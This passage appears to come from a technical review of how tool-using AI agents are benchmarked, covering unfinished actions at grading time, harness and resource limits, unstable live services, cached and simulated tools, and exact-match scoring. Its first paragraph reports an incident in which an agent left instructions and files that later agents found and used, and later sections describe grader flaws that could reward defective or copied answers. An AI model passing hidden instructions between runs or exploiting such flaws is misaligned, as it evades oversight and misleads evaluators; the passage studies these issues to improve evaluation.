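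This has also happened outside the laboratory setup. Casheekar and Tangirala cite an August 2026 incident report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, describing how one agent left instructions and files that agents in later runs found and used. They recommend counting connected runs as one unit or modeling the connection explicitly. For an assistant that is supposed to remember earlier sessions, the natural unit is the whole series of sessions.

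### Actions still unfinished at grading time

Some tools return a response before they finish the work. For example, `refund_order` might report that it has accepted the request and leave the payment to a background process. If the grader checks the database as soon as the agent stops, it finds no refund and fails the run, even though the refund appears a second later.

Casheekar and Tangirala use the term outcome finality for what is missing here. An outcome is final when no later event can change the result that the score claims to report. They tested three policies on the same replayed calls:

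| When the agent stops, the harness | Successes among 50 immediate changes | Successes among 150 delayed changes |
|---|---|---|
| Grades at once | 50 | 0 |
| Waits for the change to finish, then grades | 50 | 150 |
| Cancels any pending change, confirms the cancellation, then grades | 50 | 0 |

The agent made the same calls in every row. These results show that the policy can determine the verdict, but because the delays were built in, they don't show how often it does so in published benchmarks.

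Whether a harness can grade at once or has to wait depends on the claim being tested. It can grade at once to establish that the agent submitted a refund, but it has to wait to establish that Mara has her money. Where the harness can neither wait nor confirm a cancellation, Casheekar and Tangirala recommend reporting the result as unresolved. Waiting is also risky because it gives a harmful action time to complete.

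An ordinary trajectory may show only that the agent requested a refund, not whether it went through. One proposal is to add an open-effects record, which lists every operation or resource that might outlast the run. Each entry gives an identifier such as a job number, the status when the agent stopped, and any way the effect could reach another run. The harness can then look up each job before it decides the verdict. The software that fills the record may miss some effects, so an empty record doesn't prove that nothing is pending.

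They also read the public documentation of ten benchmarks. The documentation for six, including WebArena and OSWorld (which tests agents on desktop computers), did not cover what happens to unfinished work before grading. For two others, it covered this partly. The question did not apply to τ-bench and ToolSandbox, whose tools are simple functions that finish before they return a result. One person classified all ten benchmarks, and the benchmarks' private software may include undocumented safeguards. The problem should be small for MCP-Atlas, because its tasks only read data and its grader looks at the final answer.

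### The April 2026 re-scoring of MCP-Atlas

In April 2026, Scale AI upgraded the MCP-Atlas judge (the language model that checks the answers), added retries for temporary tool errors, and replaced the limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 tool calls.

A turn is one reply from the model, and a reply can contain several calls. Under the old limit, a model that made one call per turn could make 20 in total, while a model that made five at a time could make 100. The new limit gives both the same allowance. Scale then re-scored the models on its leaderboard. Four of them also appear in the original results from Bandi and colleagues:

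| Model | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.3% | 69.8% | +7.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 70.3% | +16.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.8% | 59.5% | +15.7 |
| o3-pro | 43.6% | 44.5% | +0.9 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-pro were almost tied and are now 15 points apart. Gemini 3 Pro trailed Claude Opus 4.5 by eight points and is now level with it, within margins of error of nearly three points on each score.

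It is impossible to tell which of the three changes caused this because they were made together, and the models' settings may also differ. The newer list labels Claude Sonnet 4.5 "thinking" and Claude Opus 4.5 "high", while the older one has no such labels for them. The identity of the last model is also slightly uncertain, since Scale AI attributes the 43.6% to "o3" in its announcement of the public release, but Bandi and colleagues attribute it to o3 Pro. Scale hasn't explained how it upgraded the judge, and its description of the scoring still lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge in the original paper.

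The new limit is generous enough that an agent with an average menu of about 15 tools could try every tool six times and still have calls left. Bandi and colleagues had warned that without strict limits, agents might find the right tool by brute force. An agent that needs five calls and one that needs 90 also count equally towards the pass rate, though the difference would matter to a company that pays for each call.

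### The same tasks in different agent programs

WildClawBench provides a cleaner comparison. Ding and colleagues gave the same 60 tasks to four models, each inside four agent programs: OpenClaw, Claude Code, Codex and Hermes Agent. These agent harnesses differ in how they describe the tools to the model and how much of the earlier conversation it still sees. The grading stayed the same, and the scores, in percent, were:

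| Model | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex | Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.3 | 48.4 | 56.8 | 50.7 |
| GLM 5 | 42.6 | 31.0 | 38.9 | 46.4 |
| MiMo V2 Pro | 40.2 | 29.9 | 35.3 | 48.1 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 33.8 | 32.0 | 35.8 | 37.1 |

MiMo V2 Pro scored 18 points higher in Hermes Agent than in Claude Code. That difference is about as large as the 17.5-point gap between first and twelfth place on the newer leaderboard in the *WildClawBench* dataset card, where every model runs in OpenClaw. GPT-5.4 came first in all four programs, but the other three models finished in a different order in each.

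Some of that reshuffling is probably chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. With only 60 tasks, WildClawBench should be at least as noisy, so a lead of one or two points means little. The gaps of ten points or more are much harder to explain by chance. Li and colleagues found a similar effect with ClawEnvKit, where full agent programs beat a bare loop by up to 15.7 points.

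Part of the difference comes from the time limit, which is 5 to 20 minutes per task. The harness grades whatever the agent has produced when time runs out. Claude Code was the slowest program for three of the four models, and Ding and colleagues report that its runs more often hit the limit before producing anything to grade, so it might look better with longer limits. None of the four models comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, whereas GPT-5.4 did best in Codex, which its own developer makes. Models may work better in programs built for them, though one example is weak evidence.

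### Time and memory limits

Ding and colleagues also varied the time limit. Doubling it raised GPT-5.4's score from 50.3% to 56.5%, and every model they tested scored much lower with half the time.

The time limit can even reverse the apparent effect of another setting. GPT-5.4 scored 52.6% with medium thinking and 45.0% with high thinking, but it ran out of time on 15 of the 60 tasks at the high setting, compared with 7 at medium. The experiment shows that long reasoning is a bad use of a short time limit, but not how the model would have done with enough time.

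Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, took the opposite approach in version 4.0 by giving every task a limit of eight hours. The strongest models now rarely or never reach it, which nearly eliminates the time limit as a cause of failure. But the score no longer reflects whether an agent took ten minutes or seven hours.

Memory limits have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, which specifies how much memory and processor time each task should have. A container system uses two numbers for each of these resources, the guaranteed amount and the ceiling at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the specified amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. It then tested six settings, from this strict one to no ceiling, with the same Claude model,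 agent program and tasks.

Raising the ceiling to three times the strict setting cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks but barely changed the success rate, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the ceiling altogether then raised the success rate by almost four points, while infrastructure failures fell by only another 1.6 points. In total, the success rate was six points higher with no ceiling than with the strict setting.

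The extra gain came from agents that could now use methods that need more resources. One task asks for a statistical model, and some agents begin by installing a large collection of data-analysis packages. Under a tight ceiling, the container runs out of memory during the installation. An agent that writes the mathematics with the standard library avoids this problem. The ceiling can therefore change how a benchmark ranks agents, because a tight ceiling favors economical agents and a loose one favors agents that make good use of plentiful resources.

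Anthropic recommends setting a container's guaranteed resources and its resource limit separately, with enough room between them to absorb spikes but not enough to change the scores. It also recommends being skeptical of leads of less than three points unless the setups match. The effect of extra memory depends on the task. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Tasks like those in MCP-Atlas, which mostly fetch and combine information, probably depend on memory even less, except where the agent runs code.

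Changing the setup doesn't always reorder the models. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and fixed them. The scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their order hardly changed. Even so, scores from the original and fixed versions aren't directly comparable.

Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show which results remain comparable. The first number changes when the tasks, tools or resource limits change, and everyone must then run the agents again. The second changes when only the grader changes, and old runs can then be regraded if the harness kept what the grader needs. A change to the third leaves old scores valid. Under this rule, MCP-Atlas's new call limit and retries would have required a new first number. Scale kept the old name, and its leaderboard page still gives Claude Opus 4.5 a pass rate of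 62.3% in the text and 69.8% in the table.

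## Keeping live tools and data stable enough to compare agents

A fair comparison requires every agent to work under the same conditions. Restarting a container gives each agent the same files and server software, but many MCP servers only forward requests to external services such as GitHub or Airbnb. Benchmark operators can't control what these live services return, and the services change, fail and limit how many requests they accept.

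One task in *LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is to find the five most recently opened unresolved issues (bug reports and requests) in Kubernetes, a large open-source project. Suppose a benchmark builder stores the correct list on Monday, and on Tuesday someone opens a new issue, which pushes the fifth one off the list. An agent that does the task perfectly on Tuesday matches only four of the five stored issues and fails an exact comparison, even though the same work would have passed on Monday.

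Kamiński and colleagues measured how common such changes are by resending the calls from 246 recorded runs to the live servers, without a model. Of the 938 calls that completed, 33% returned the same result as before. Legal databases supplied 46% of the calls, so they heavily influence that overall figure. The rate was 90% for developer tools but 19% for science and health sources. A different result doesn't always change the answer to the task, but with differences this large, rerunning old tasks would distort results in some subjects more than others.

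How often services break altogether is less clear. Kamiński and colleagues could attribute only 0.4% of results to a changed interface or missing data, but another 320 calls failed for unknown reasons. If all of those failures were permanent, the share would be 26%. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested remote MCP servers every week for 12 weeks, and the share in working order fell from 72.7% to 52.0%.

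### Questions with fixed answers

MCP-Atlas (Bandi et al.) avoids most of the problem by asking only questions whose answers should stay the same. Some are about the past, and others are about data the builders added themselves, such as the advertising campaigns in Notion. Under these rules, the Kubernetes task might become a question about the first five issues opened in 2020.

This approach rules out current information and still needs the services to work. Bandi and colleagues acknowledge that outages, request limits and changes to the service behind a server can affect results even when the server's software is pinned. Pinned software can also stop running. Liu and colleagues found that old versions of MCP servers often failed because web addresses no longer worked or other software they relied on had changed.

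Actions that change data also cause problems on production services, the ones real customers use. A posted message or a refund remains after the container is gone and changes what the next agent finds, and a mistake could reach real people or cost money. This is why MCP-Atlas only reads data. Kamiński and colleagues allow changes, but only on servers that run in a sandbox, a closed environment with no outside effects. Tasks that change data make up 12% of their collection and are harder to reproduce, partly because a file or database table they need may be missing when the agent starts.

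Some builders let agents change data on real services. *MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) includes tasks in which agents set up projects on GitHub, and its graders check that the right branches exist. This is practical when the builders control the account, but someone still has to restore it between runs.

### Finding the correct answer at test time

Luo and colleagues also kept questions about current data. They wrote 84 checking programs for 231 tasks on 11 real servers. Four check the format of an answer, and 32 compare the answer with a stored one. The other 48 are dynamic evaluators, which fetch the correct answer during grading, such as the price of a future flight, the weather in a particular place or the number of issues in a GitHub repository.

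Luo and colleagues preferred grading with programs to using an LLM judge, partly because a judge's knowledge is fixed while the data changes. This is a good objection to a judge that relies on that knowledge, but not to one that is given the current correct answer along with the agent's.

Dynamic evaluators take much more human work, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. With them, the grader also reads the data later than the agent does. If an agent lists the Kubernetes issues at 10:00 and the grader looks at 10:05, an issue opened in between makes a correct answer fail. The published results show no obvious sign of this, since nine of 15 models passed a larger share of the dynamic checks than of the checks against stored answers. But the two sets of checks cover different questions, so a moderate effect could go unnoticed. Regrading an old run also requires the answer the evaluator fetched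 at the time, so the harness has to save it.

Yin and colleagues narrow the time gap by running a reference agent in parallel with the agent under test. Each of their 101 tasks has a plan that lists the tool calls, their arguments and the code for extracting the answer. When a test starts, the reference agent follows the plan while the agent under test works from the user's request alone. An LLM judge then compares the two results on a scale from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as success.

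Revising the plans took about 120 hours of expert time, and each test needs a second live run. The reference agent is a language model (GPT-4.1), so it could make mistakes, although Yin and colleagues checked each plan in at least three runs. The two agents may also read the same source several minutes apart.

Both methods keep the verdict accurate as the data changes, but they do not give every agent the same task. Another task in LiveMCP-101 is to find every Airbnb listing at $150 to $160 a night within a 12-minute walk of a basketball arena, for a game exactly 60 days away. One agent might have to find two suitable listings, while an agent tested a week later might have to find fifteen. Testing all the models on the same day would help, but a new model's score still wouldn't be comparable with one from last year.

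### Cached responses

A benchmark can also store the responses of live services and reuse them. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) did this in *StableToolBench* for the larger of the two benchmarks called ToolBench, which relied on thousands of online APIs (interfaces through which one program calls another). Only 44.4% of their test calls to those APIs still succeeded, and every method they reran scored lower than in the original ToolBench results.

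Dead APIs and an inconsistent judge both made ToolBench scores unstable. The judge first labeled each task solvable or unsolvable, then automatically passed any run on an unsolvable task. Over six rounds with the same 200 tasks, the number it labeled solvable ranged from 116 to 168. Guo, Cheng and colleagues therefore fixed the list of solvable tasks and used a stronger judge. With this more stable grading, scores fell considerably when they disabled up to half of the working tools.

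Their replacement server handles each call as follows:

1. It looks for an earlier call to the same tool with the same arguments and returns the stored response if there is one.
2. If there is none, it calls the real API.
3. If the real API fails, a language model writes a plausible response, using the API's documentation and up to five stored calls as examples.
4. The server saves the new response for next time.

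This keeps a large collection of tools usable, but some of the data is invented. A model can produce a correctly formatted stock quote with the wrong price. Later agents that repeat a call also receive the response cached for the first agent that made it, and the cache can mix data from different dates.

This design doesn't suit tasks that change data, because the server looks up a call by its tool and arguments and ignores what happened earlier in the run. If an agent refunds Mara's order and then calls `list_orders` again to check, it would get the response stored before the refund and might reasonably conclude that the refund had failed.

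Researchers still develop and use this approach. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) describes a model trained to imitate more than 7,000 APIs and then trained further on real calls collected for StableToolBench. *ParaTool* (2026) uses StableToolBench as one of its tests.

### Replaying a recorded world

For their main results, Kamiński and colleagues had the agent work in a replay of the run from which they derived the task, so no call reached a live service. When the agent makes a call, the replay software returns the result of a recorded call with similar enough arguments, or an error if there isn't one. Every model therefore sees the same data, and the agent can still make extra calls or work in a different order.

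However, replay can reject a perfectly good solution. In the task that compares Apple, Microsoft and Google, this would happen as follows:

1. The recorded run gets a year of share prices with a tool called `download`.
2. The grading rules accept either `download` or `get_price_history`, because both can supply the prices.
3. A new agent calls `get_price_history`, which would work on the live server.
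4. The recording contains no call to that tool, so the agent gets an error.
5. Unless the agent switches to `download`, its run never produces the required price history, and the grader fails it.

Kamiński and colleagues use these two tools to illustrate the freedom their grading allows, but under their replay rule only `download` returns data. They treat their scores as lower bounds, partly because replay fails routes like this one. They also can't show that strict scoring lowers every model's score by the same amount, so an agent that tends to choose the recorded tools may have an advantage.

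The matching rule can also be too loose. It accepts a similarity of 0.75 and compares the arguments as text when comparing them directly isn't enough. The order numbers O-917 and O-918 have a text similarity of 0.8, so an agent that asked about the wrong order might receive data about the right one.

The software also has a live mode, which allows any route. The leaderboard doesn't use it, because a model's score would then depend on the day of the test.

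### Simulated applications

AutomationBench replaces live services with simulated applications. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, each task sets up a small fictional company in these applications, with the same records for every model. The applications imitate the required fields and error messages of the real ones but keep all their data locally, so agents can send emails and change customer records without affecting anyone.

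A simulated company can still contain outdated information. In one task, the agent has to convert a €120,000 deal into dollars using a spreadsheet that lists an exchange rate of 1.10 from January 10 and another of 1.30 from January 25. The agent has to notice which rate is newer to get the correct amount, $156,000, which stays the same however the real exchange rate moves.

The approaches compare like this:

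| Approach | Same data for every agent? | Can it ask about today's data? | Can an agent use a route nobody recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers (MCP-Atlas) | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Answer fetched during grading (MCP-Universe) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Parallel reference agent (LiveMCP-101) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cache with simulated responses (StableToolBench) | Once a response is stored | Not reliably | Yes, but the data may be invented |
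| Full replay (DynamicMCPBench) | Yes | No | No |
| Simulated applications (AutomationBench) | Yes | No | Yes, if the simulation supports it |

Simulation seems best for comparing agents on tasks that change data. Its main drawback is that someone has to build every application, and a simulated tool may not work as described.

### An audit of simulated tools

Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, looked for such mismatches. They examined 34 tools that are supposed to change data, in four benchmarks: MedAgentBench (patient records), τ²-bench (customer service), AgentDojo (security) and MM-ToolSandbox (tasks involving images). They treated each tool's description as a contract and checked it in four steps:

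1. A person or a language model turns each promise in the description into a condition that a program can check.
2. A program starts a fresh environment, records its state, calls the tool and records the state again.
3. A person confirms any mismatch by reading the tool's code.
4. A script finds the tasks whose graders read data that the defect affects.

For example, the τ²-bench tool `refuel_data` adds mobile data to a phone line. Its description requires the line to be active, but the programmers had disabled the check for this. When the program tried to add 40 GB to a suspended line, the tool added the data, billed the customer $80 and reported success.

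MedAgentBench did not fit this software, so the researchers checked it by hand. Across the four benchmarks, they confirmed seven defects in tools:

| Benchmark | Tool | Expected behavior | Actual behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | Requests that write to a patient's record | Change the record | Report success but change nothing |
| τ²-bench | `refuel_data` | Reject lines that are not active | Accepts and bills suspended lines |
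| τ²-bench | `cancel_reservation` | Free the seats on a canceled flight booking | Leaves the seats taken |
| AgentDojo | `update_scheduled_transaction` | Turn a recurring payment on or off | Can't turn it off, but reports success |
| AgentDojo | `reserve_car_rental` | Store the end time | Leaves it out, but repeats it in the confirmation |
| AgentDojo | `invite_user_to_slack` | Send an invitation to an email address | Never uses the address |
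| MM-ToolSandbox | `venmo_social` | Sort results as requested | Ignores the requested order |

They don't object to simplification if the agent can see it. By design, MedAgentBench does not execute writes, as its paper explains, but the agent receives a message that its request was "accepted and executed successfully".

The MedAgentBench graders then treat that message as evidence. In the 150 tasks that call for an action, no grader reads the patient's record afterwards to check the change. The published success rates on these tasks, which range from 0% to 71.33% across 12 models, therefore measure whether the agent sent a suitable request, which is a useful skill, but not whether it successfully changed the record.

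The effect on τ²-bench scores is less certain. Of the full set of 2,285 phone-company tasks, 1,135 have graders that read data affected by the `refuel_data` defect, but none of the reference solutions triggers it. Bellibatlu and colleagues constructed 1,120 runs in which a line is suspended, topped up and then reactivated. The grader passed all of them with the original tool and failed all of them with the repaired tool, which correctly refused the top-up, so the expected data was never added. These runs show that the grader can reward the defect, but not that agents often benefit from it. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't claim that any defect changed a particular published score.

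They probably missed some defects. When they planted 51 defects in real tools, their checker caught only 11. They had found most of the defects in the table by reading code before the checker confirmed them. They then examined all 25 AgentDojo tools that change data and found that at least five did not match their descriptions. The audit did not cover AutomationBench, so it is no evidence that Zapier's applications have similar faults. It does show why a stable simulation needs checking, since a defect that is the same in every run won't make the scores vary.

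### When servers change their tools

Testing agents on frozen tools also doesn't show whether they would rank the same after the next update. Liu and colleagues traced the published versions of 515 MCP servers and found that developers had changed 32.5% of the original tools and retired another 22.1%.

To test the effect on agents, they had a language model rewrite the code of 123 servers over several rounds. In each round it made one of 11 kinds of change, such as adding a tool or rewording a description, and automated tests checked that the revised tools still worked. Agents then attempted the same 201 tasks with the original servers and with versions from two later stages. An LLM judge scored how well they fulfilled each task on a scale from 1 to 10:

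| Model | Original servers | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |

The three strongest models scored almost the same on the original servers, but Claude Opus 4.6 led by half a point after five rounds. A benchmark that tested only the original servers would not have shown this difference.

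Even a small change in the wording of a tool's description can affect an agent's score. In one task, the agent had to find morning high-speed trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original server, it searched by city and got trains between all the stations. The revised description of the ticket tool included a hint that another tool could look up station codes. The agent followed the hint, searched between only one pair of stations and missed the other trains. Its score fell from 10 to 5, although the ticket tool still worked.

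Adding tools lowered scores the most, by an average of 0.96 points, while rewriting tool descriptions lowered them by 0.81. Removing tools made little difference. These estimates are rough because each stage combines several rounds of changes. Other benchmarks give mixed support for the effect of adding tools. Look-alike distractors had a weak effect in DynamicMCPBench, but some older models did worse in MCP-Universe when Luo and colleagues connected unrelated servers.

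Liu and colleagues interpret the declines as a failure to adapt to changing tools. But in the main experiment each run starts with an empty history, so the agent has no earlier way of working to abandon. Another explanation is that the tasks suit the servers the builders wrote and tested them for. In a smaller test with real software versions, GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with the current servers and 6.63 with older ones. This fits the second explanation, because the score fell even though the change was to older software.

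## Exact-match scoring of calls and answers

Exact-match scoring compares what an agent did with one stored correct version. The stored version may be a list of tool calls, such as the reference solution for Mara's refund, or a final answer, such as a name or number. Scoring the calls and scoring the answer can give different results, because an agent can make the expected calls and then misreport the outcome, or reach the expected answer through different calls.

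### Comparing a single call

Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, the page for a public adaptation of the Berkeley leaderboard, gives a typical task. A die lands on six 60% of the time, and the user wants to know the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model sees one function, and the stored call is:

```
calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)
```

Comparing this as raw text would fail a model that left out the spaces or put `p` first. BFCL instead parses the call into an abstract syntax tree, which keeps the function name, argument names and values but drops punctuation and spacing. According to *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025), the grader then checks the name, the arguments and their types. List elements must be in the stored order. If a request needs several calls, one wrong call fails the whole task.

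BFCL has also graded some tasks by executing the call and checking its output. A model could count the rolls that are not sixes and call the function with `k=15` and `p=0.4`. This call returns the same probability, so a check of the output could pass it, but a comparison of arguments would fail it.

Some arguments have several correct values, so BFCL stores a list of accepted ones. *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, 2025) reports that the list for a question about humidity in Miami is "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL". The grader therefore rejects "Miami, FL", which is correct, but accepts "FL", which names only the state.

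An overall BFCL score now covers much more than parsed calls. Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the page for the official software, lists web search and memory among the later additions. It also notes that the summary scores count skipped categories as zero, so a partial run can look like poor performance.

### Comparing a series of calls

When a task needs several calls, the builder also has to decide whether order and extra calls matter. Let the stored solution be the calls *r*₁ to *r*ₙ and the agent's run the calls *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, and let μ(*p*, *r*) equal 1 when call *p* matches call *r*. Two common rules are:

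- **Strict sequence:** the run passes if *m* = *n* and μ(*p*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ) = 1 for every *i*.
- **Required calls:** the run passes if the grader can pair every stored call with a different matching call from the agent. Order doesn't matter, and the agent may make extra calls.

The builder must also decide what counts as a matching tool call. *AuditKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for evaluating models and agents, offers three main settings. The strictest requires the same tool name and identical arguments, the middle one allows additional arguments, and the loosest compares only tool names.

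If additional arguments are allowed, a grader that pairs each agent call with the first stored call it fits can fail a correct run. Suppose `list_orders` can filter by status, and the stored solution contains a call for all of Mara's orders, followed by one for her lost orders. If the agent makes the filtered call first, the grader will pair it with the unfiltered stored call. The agent's unfiltered call then can't match the remaining stored call, which requires the filter. AuditKIT avoids this by searching for the pairing that matches the most calls.

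Now suppose that Mara placed the missing order in November 2026, and that `list_orders` accepts a starting date. The stored solution is:

```
find_customer(email="mara@example.com")
list_orders(customer_id="C-204", from_date="2026-11-01")
refund_order(order_id="O-917")
```

The server understands several date formats, and the menu also has a tool called `orders_by_email`. If a match requires identical arguments, the two rules give these verdicts:

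| What the agent does | Is the outcome right? | Strict sequence | Required calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the three stored calls | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| Writes the date as "Nov 1, 2026" | Yes | Fail | Fail |
| Repeats `list_orders` to confirm the status | Yes | Fail | Pass |
| Finds the order with `orders_by_email`, then refunds it | Yes | Fail | Fail |
| Makes the three stored calls, then also refunds O-881 | No | Fail | Pass |

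The builder can fix the date problem by converting all dates to one format before comparing them. To handle the alternative tool, AuditKIT lets a builder store several valid routes, but someone has to think of each one in advance. The last row is the most worrying, because a rule that allows any extra call also allows harmful ones. A builder could allow extra lookups but fail any extra call that changes data.

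### MCPAgentBench and its single stored solution

To avoid the problem of alternative routes, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) edited the tasks and tools in *MCPAgentBench* by hand until each of the 178 tasks had, in their judgment, only one solution. (This benchmark is separate from MCP-AgentBench.) The 141 tools have real definitions but run simulated code, and in the main tests the agent chose from 20 tools.

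Their Task Finish Score (TFS) requires the agent's set of calls to be identical to the stored set, in any order. An unnecessary call to another tool therefore fails the run. Where a tool's correct arguments are not unique, the grader compares only the name. Each task counts in proportion to its number of stored calls, *n*ᵢ:

TFS = Σ (*f*ᵢ × *n*ᵢ) ÷ Σ *n*ᵢ, where *f*ᵢ is 1 if the agent finished task *i* and 0 otherwise

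An agent that passes a one-call task and fails a three-call task scores 25%, not 50%.

A second measure, the Task Efficiency Finish Score (TEFS), also requires the agent to make calls one after another or in parallel exactly as the stored solution does. On everyday tasks with two calls, the scores were:

| Model | Parallel tasks, TFS | Parallel tasks, TEFS | Serial tasks, TFS | Serial tasks, TEFS |
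|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.75 | 93.75 | 86.25 | 51.25 |
| o3 | 85.00 | 0.00 | 80.00 | 80.00 |
| GPT-5 | 73.75 | 0.00 | 77.50 | 77.50 |

The two OpenAI models made their calls one at a time, so they scored zero wherever the stored solution was parallel. Liu, Liu and colleagues treat this as a serious weakness in parallel tool use. Making calls in series takes longer, but the calls were the right ones, and *AuditKIT* warns that making independent calls in series can be correct. The choice of measure also affects the ranking. Across all tasks, o3 came second on TFS with 66.0, but it scored 28.5 points lower on TEFS and fell out of the top three.

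Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 35 points on serial tasks, which Liu, Liu and colleagues attribute to the model sending calls in parallel that should have been sequential. However, these runs had already passed on TFS, so their calls matched the stored ones. Either the second call needed nothing from the first, the grader didn't check the second call's arguments, or the model guessed a value correctly. In the first two cases, it seems doubtful that the stored order should be required.

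### T1-Bench and full reproduction

Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *T1-BENCH*, test agents in conversations with a simulated customer who wants to book flights, hotels, restaurants and similar services. The benchmark has 76 tools and 525 conversation templates. A run passes only if it meets three conditions:

1. The agent calls every stored tool at least as often as the stored solution does.
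2. The agent's calls contain every stored argument with the right value.
3. The grader executes each stored call and finds an identical output somewhere in the conversation.

Extra calls don't fail a run. A call made at the wrong moment can fail the third condition, for example one that lists bookings before a cancellation instead of after it. But this condition only makes the test stricter, because an agent that gets the same output with different arguments still fails the second condition. Such a call would pass under API-Bank's older rule, which was based on what a call did and returned.

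Each model attempted the tasks three times, and an LLM judge separately rated how helpful the conversations were:

| Model | At least one of three runs passes | All three runs pass | Helpfulness, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 61.3% | 41.1% | 4.95 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 56.0% | 28.4% | 4.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.7% | 34.5% | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 4.81 |

Gemma 4 E2B is a very small model, so it would be surprising if it really did these tasks better than GPT-5.4. One possible explanation is that the larger models often helped the customer in ways the templates did not anticipate. Another is that the simulated customer, itself a Gemma model, was easier for other Gemma models to work with.

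The judge's high ratings don't show how many of the failed runs served the customer correctly. The judge is also a Gemma model, and it rated helpfulness and coherence, not whether the agent made the right booking. Its ratings correlated only moderately with people's ratings (0.53 for helpfulness and 0.46 for coherence, across 60 conversations). Experts would have to read the failed runs to find out.

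Every model scored zero on the scenarios that combine eight or eleven services. Winata and colleagues made the requests in these scenarios deliberately abstract, so the agent has to infer what the customer wants and then reproduce every stored call. Abstract requests are poorly suited to exact-match grading because they usually allow more than one reasonable response.

### Matching a final answer

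GAIA is a set of more than 450 questions that may require web searches, files and other tools. The grader checks only a short final answer, not the tool calls. Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* calls this "quasi exact match", meaning the scorer removes some formatting differences before it compares the agent's answer with the correct one.

The instructions do part of the work. They tell the agent to end with a marked final answer consisting of a number, as few words as possible or a comma-separated list. They also tell it to leave out articles, abbreviations and units unless the question asks for them. The scoring code that Hugging Face publishes then applies one of three rules, depending on the stored answer. These examples are invented, but the verdicts follow from the code:

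| Stored answer | What the scorer does | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1250 | Removes dollar signs, percent signs and commas, then compares the values | "$1,250.00" | "1250 km" |
| Saint Petersburg | Removes spaces and punctuation and ignores capitals | "saint-petersburg" | "St. Petersburg" |
| apples, pears | Splits the list at commas or semicolons, then compares the items in order | "Apples; pears" | "pears, apples" |

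Correct dates can also fail. If the stored answer is "January 25, 2026", the code treats it as a two-item list because of the comma. An answer of "25 January 2026" has no comma, so it counts as one item and fails. Specifying the date format in the question avoids this.

Normalization can also let wrong answers through. In *Mistake in gaia's scoring function*, site user amedhat describes a puzzle that gives the agent a block of letters and asks for the hidden sentence, "The seagull glided peacefully to my chair." The whole task is to work out where the spaces go, but the scorer deletes all spaces, so an agent could pass by copying the letters. A member of the GAIA team replied that they had missed this when designing the scorer. The flaw affects only one known question, but it shows that a normalization rule has to suit the skill being tested.

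Small grading errors matter more as scores approach 100%. The leading entry on GAIA's private test set, dated June 2026, scored 93.36%. Less than 7% of its answers were marked wrong, so even a few correct answers in an unexpected form could make up a noticeable share of those.

### Where exact matching works well

Exact matching costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same record the same score. Researchers can rescore thousands of old runs after correcting a stored answer, and anyone can read the code to see why a run failed. *Notation Matters* (2026), which compares ways of writing tool descriptions and calls, describes BFCL as the most reproducible of its four benchmarks because BFCL's grader avoids the cost and variability of an LLM judge. The agent's behavior can still vary between runs.

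The method suits single calls whose arguments follow directly from the request, as in the die problem. It also suits questions with one short answer, as long as that answer doesn't change over time.

A third good use of exact matching is testing whether the agent correctly avoids calling a tool. *PluginEval* (2026) includes requests for which any tool call is an error, and others for which one particular tool is off limits. The grader only has to check whether a forbidden call occurred, so other differences in wording or route don't affect the score. But a model that never used tools would get a perfect score on these requests. *PluginEval* therefore also calculates accuracy over all requests, including those that need tools, where the agent must make every required call with correct arguments.

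### Errors when several wordings or routes are valid

To measure how much wording matters, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor had a language model rephrase the requests in 200 BFCL tasks without changing their meaning, then scored nine models on both versions. Rephrasing lowered the scores by 8 to 19%. Between 70 and 90% of the errors were mismatched argument values, like "Miami, FL", and the researchers blame most of the failures on the grader.

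They checked 50 of the rephrased requests by hand and found no change in meaning, which supports their explanation. But they don't report how many of the mismatched values were acceptable, so it is uncertain how many of the failures were grading errors. With the original wording, the models passed 90.5 to 97.5% of tasks, so at most 2.5 to 9.5% could be false negatives. The stored values fit the original requests fairly well but become less reliable when people phrase the same requests differently.

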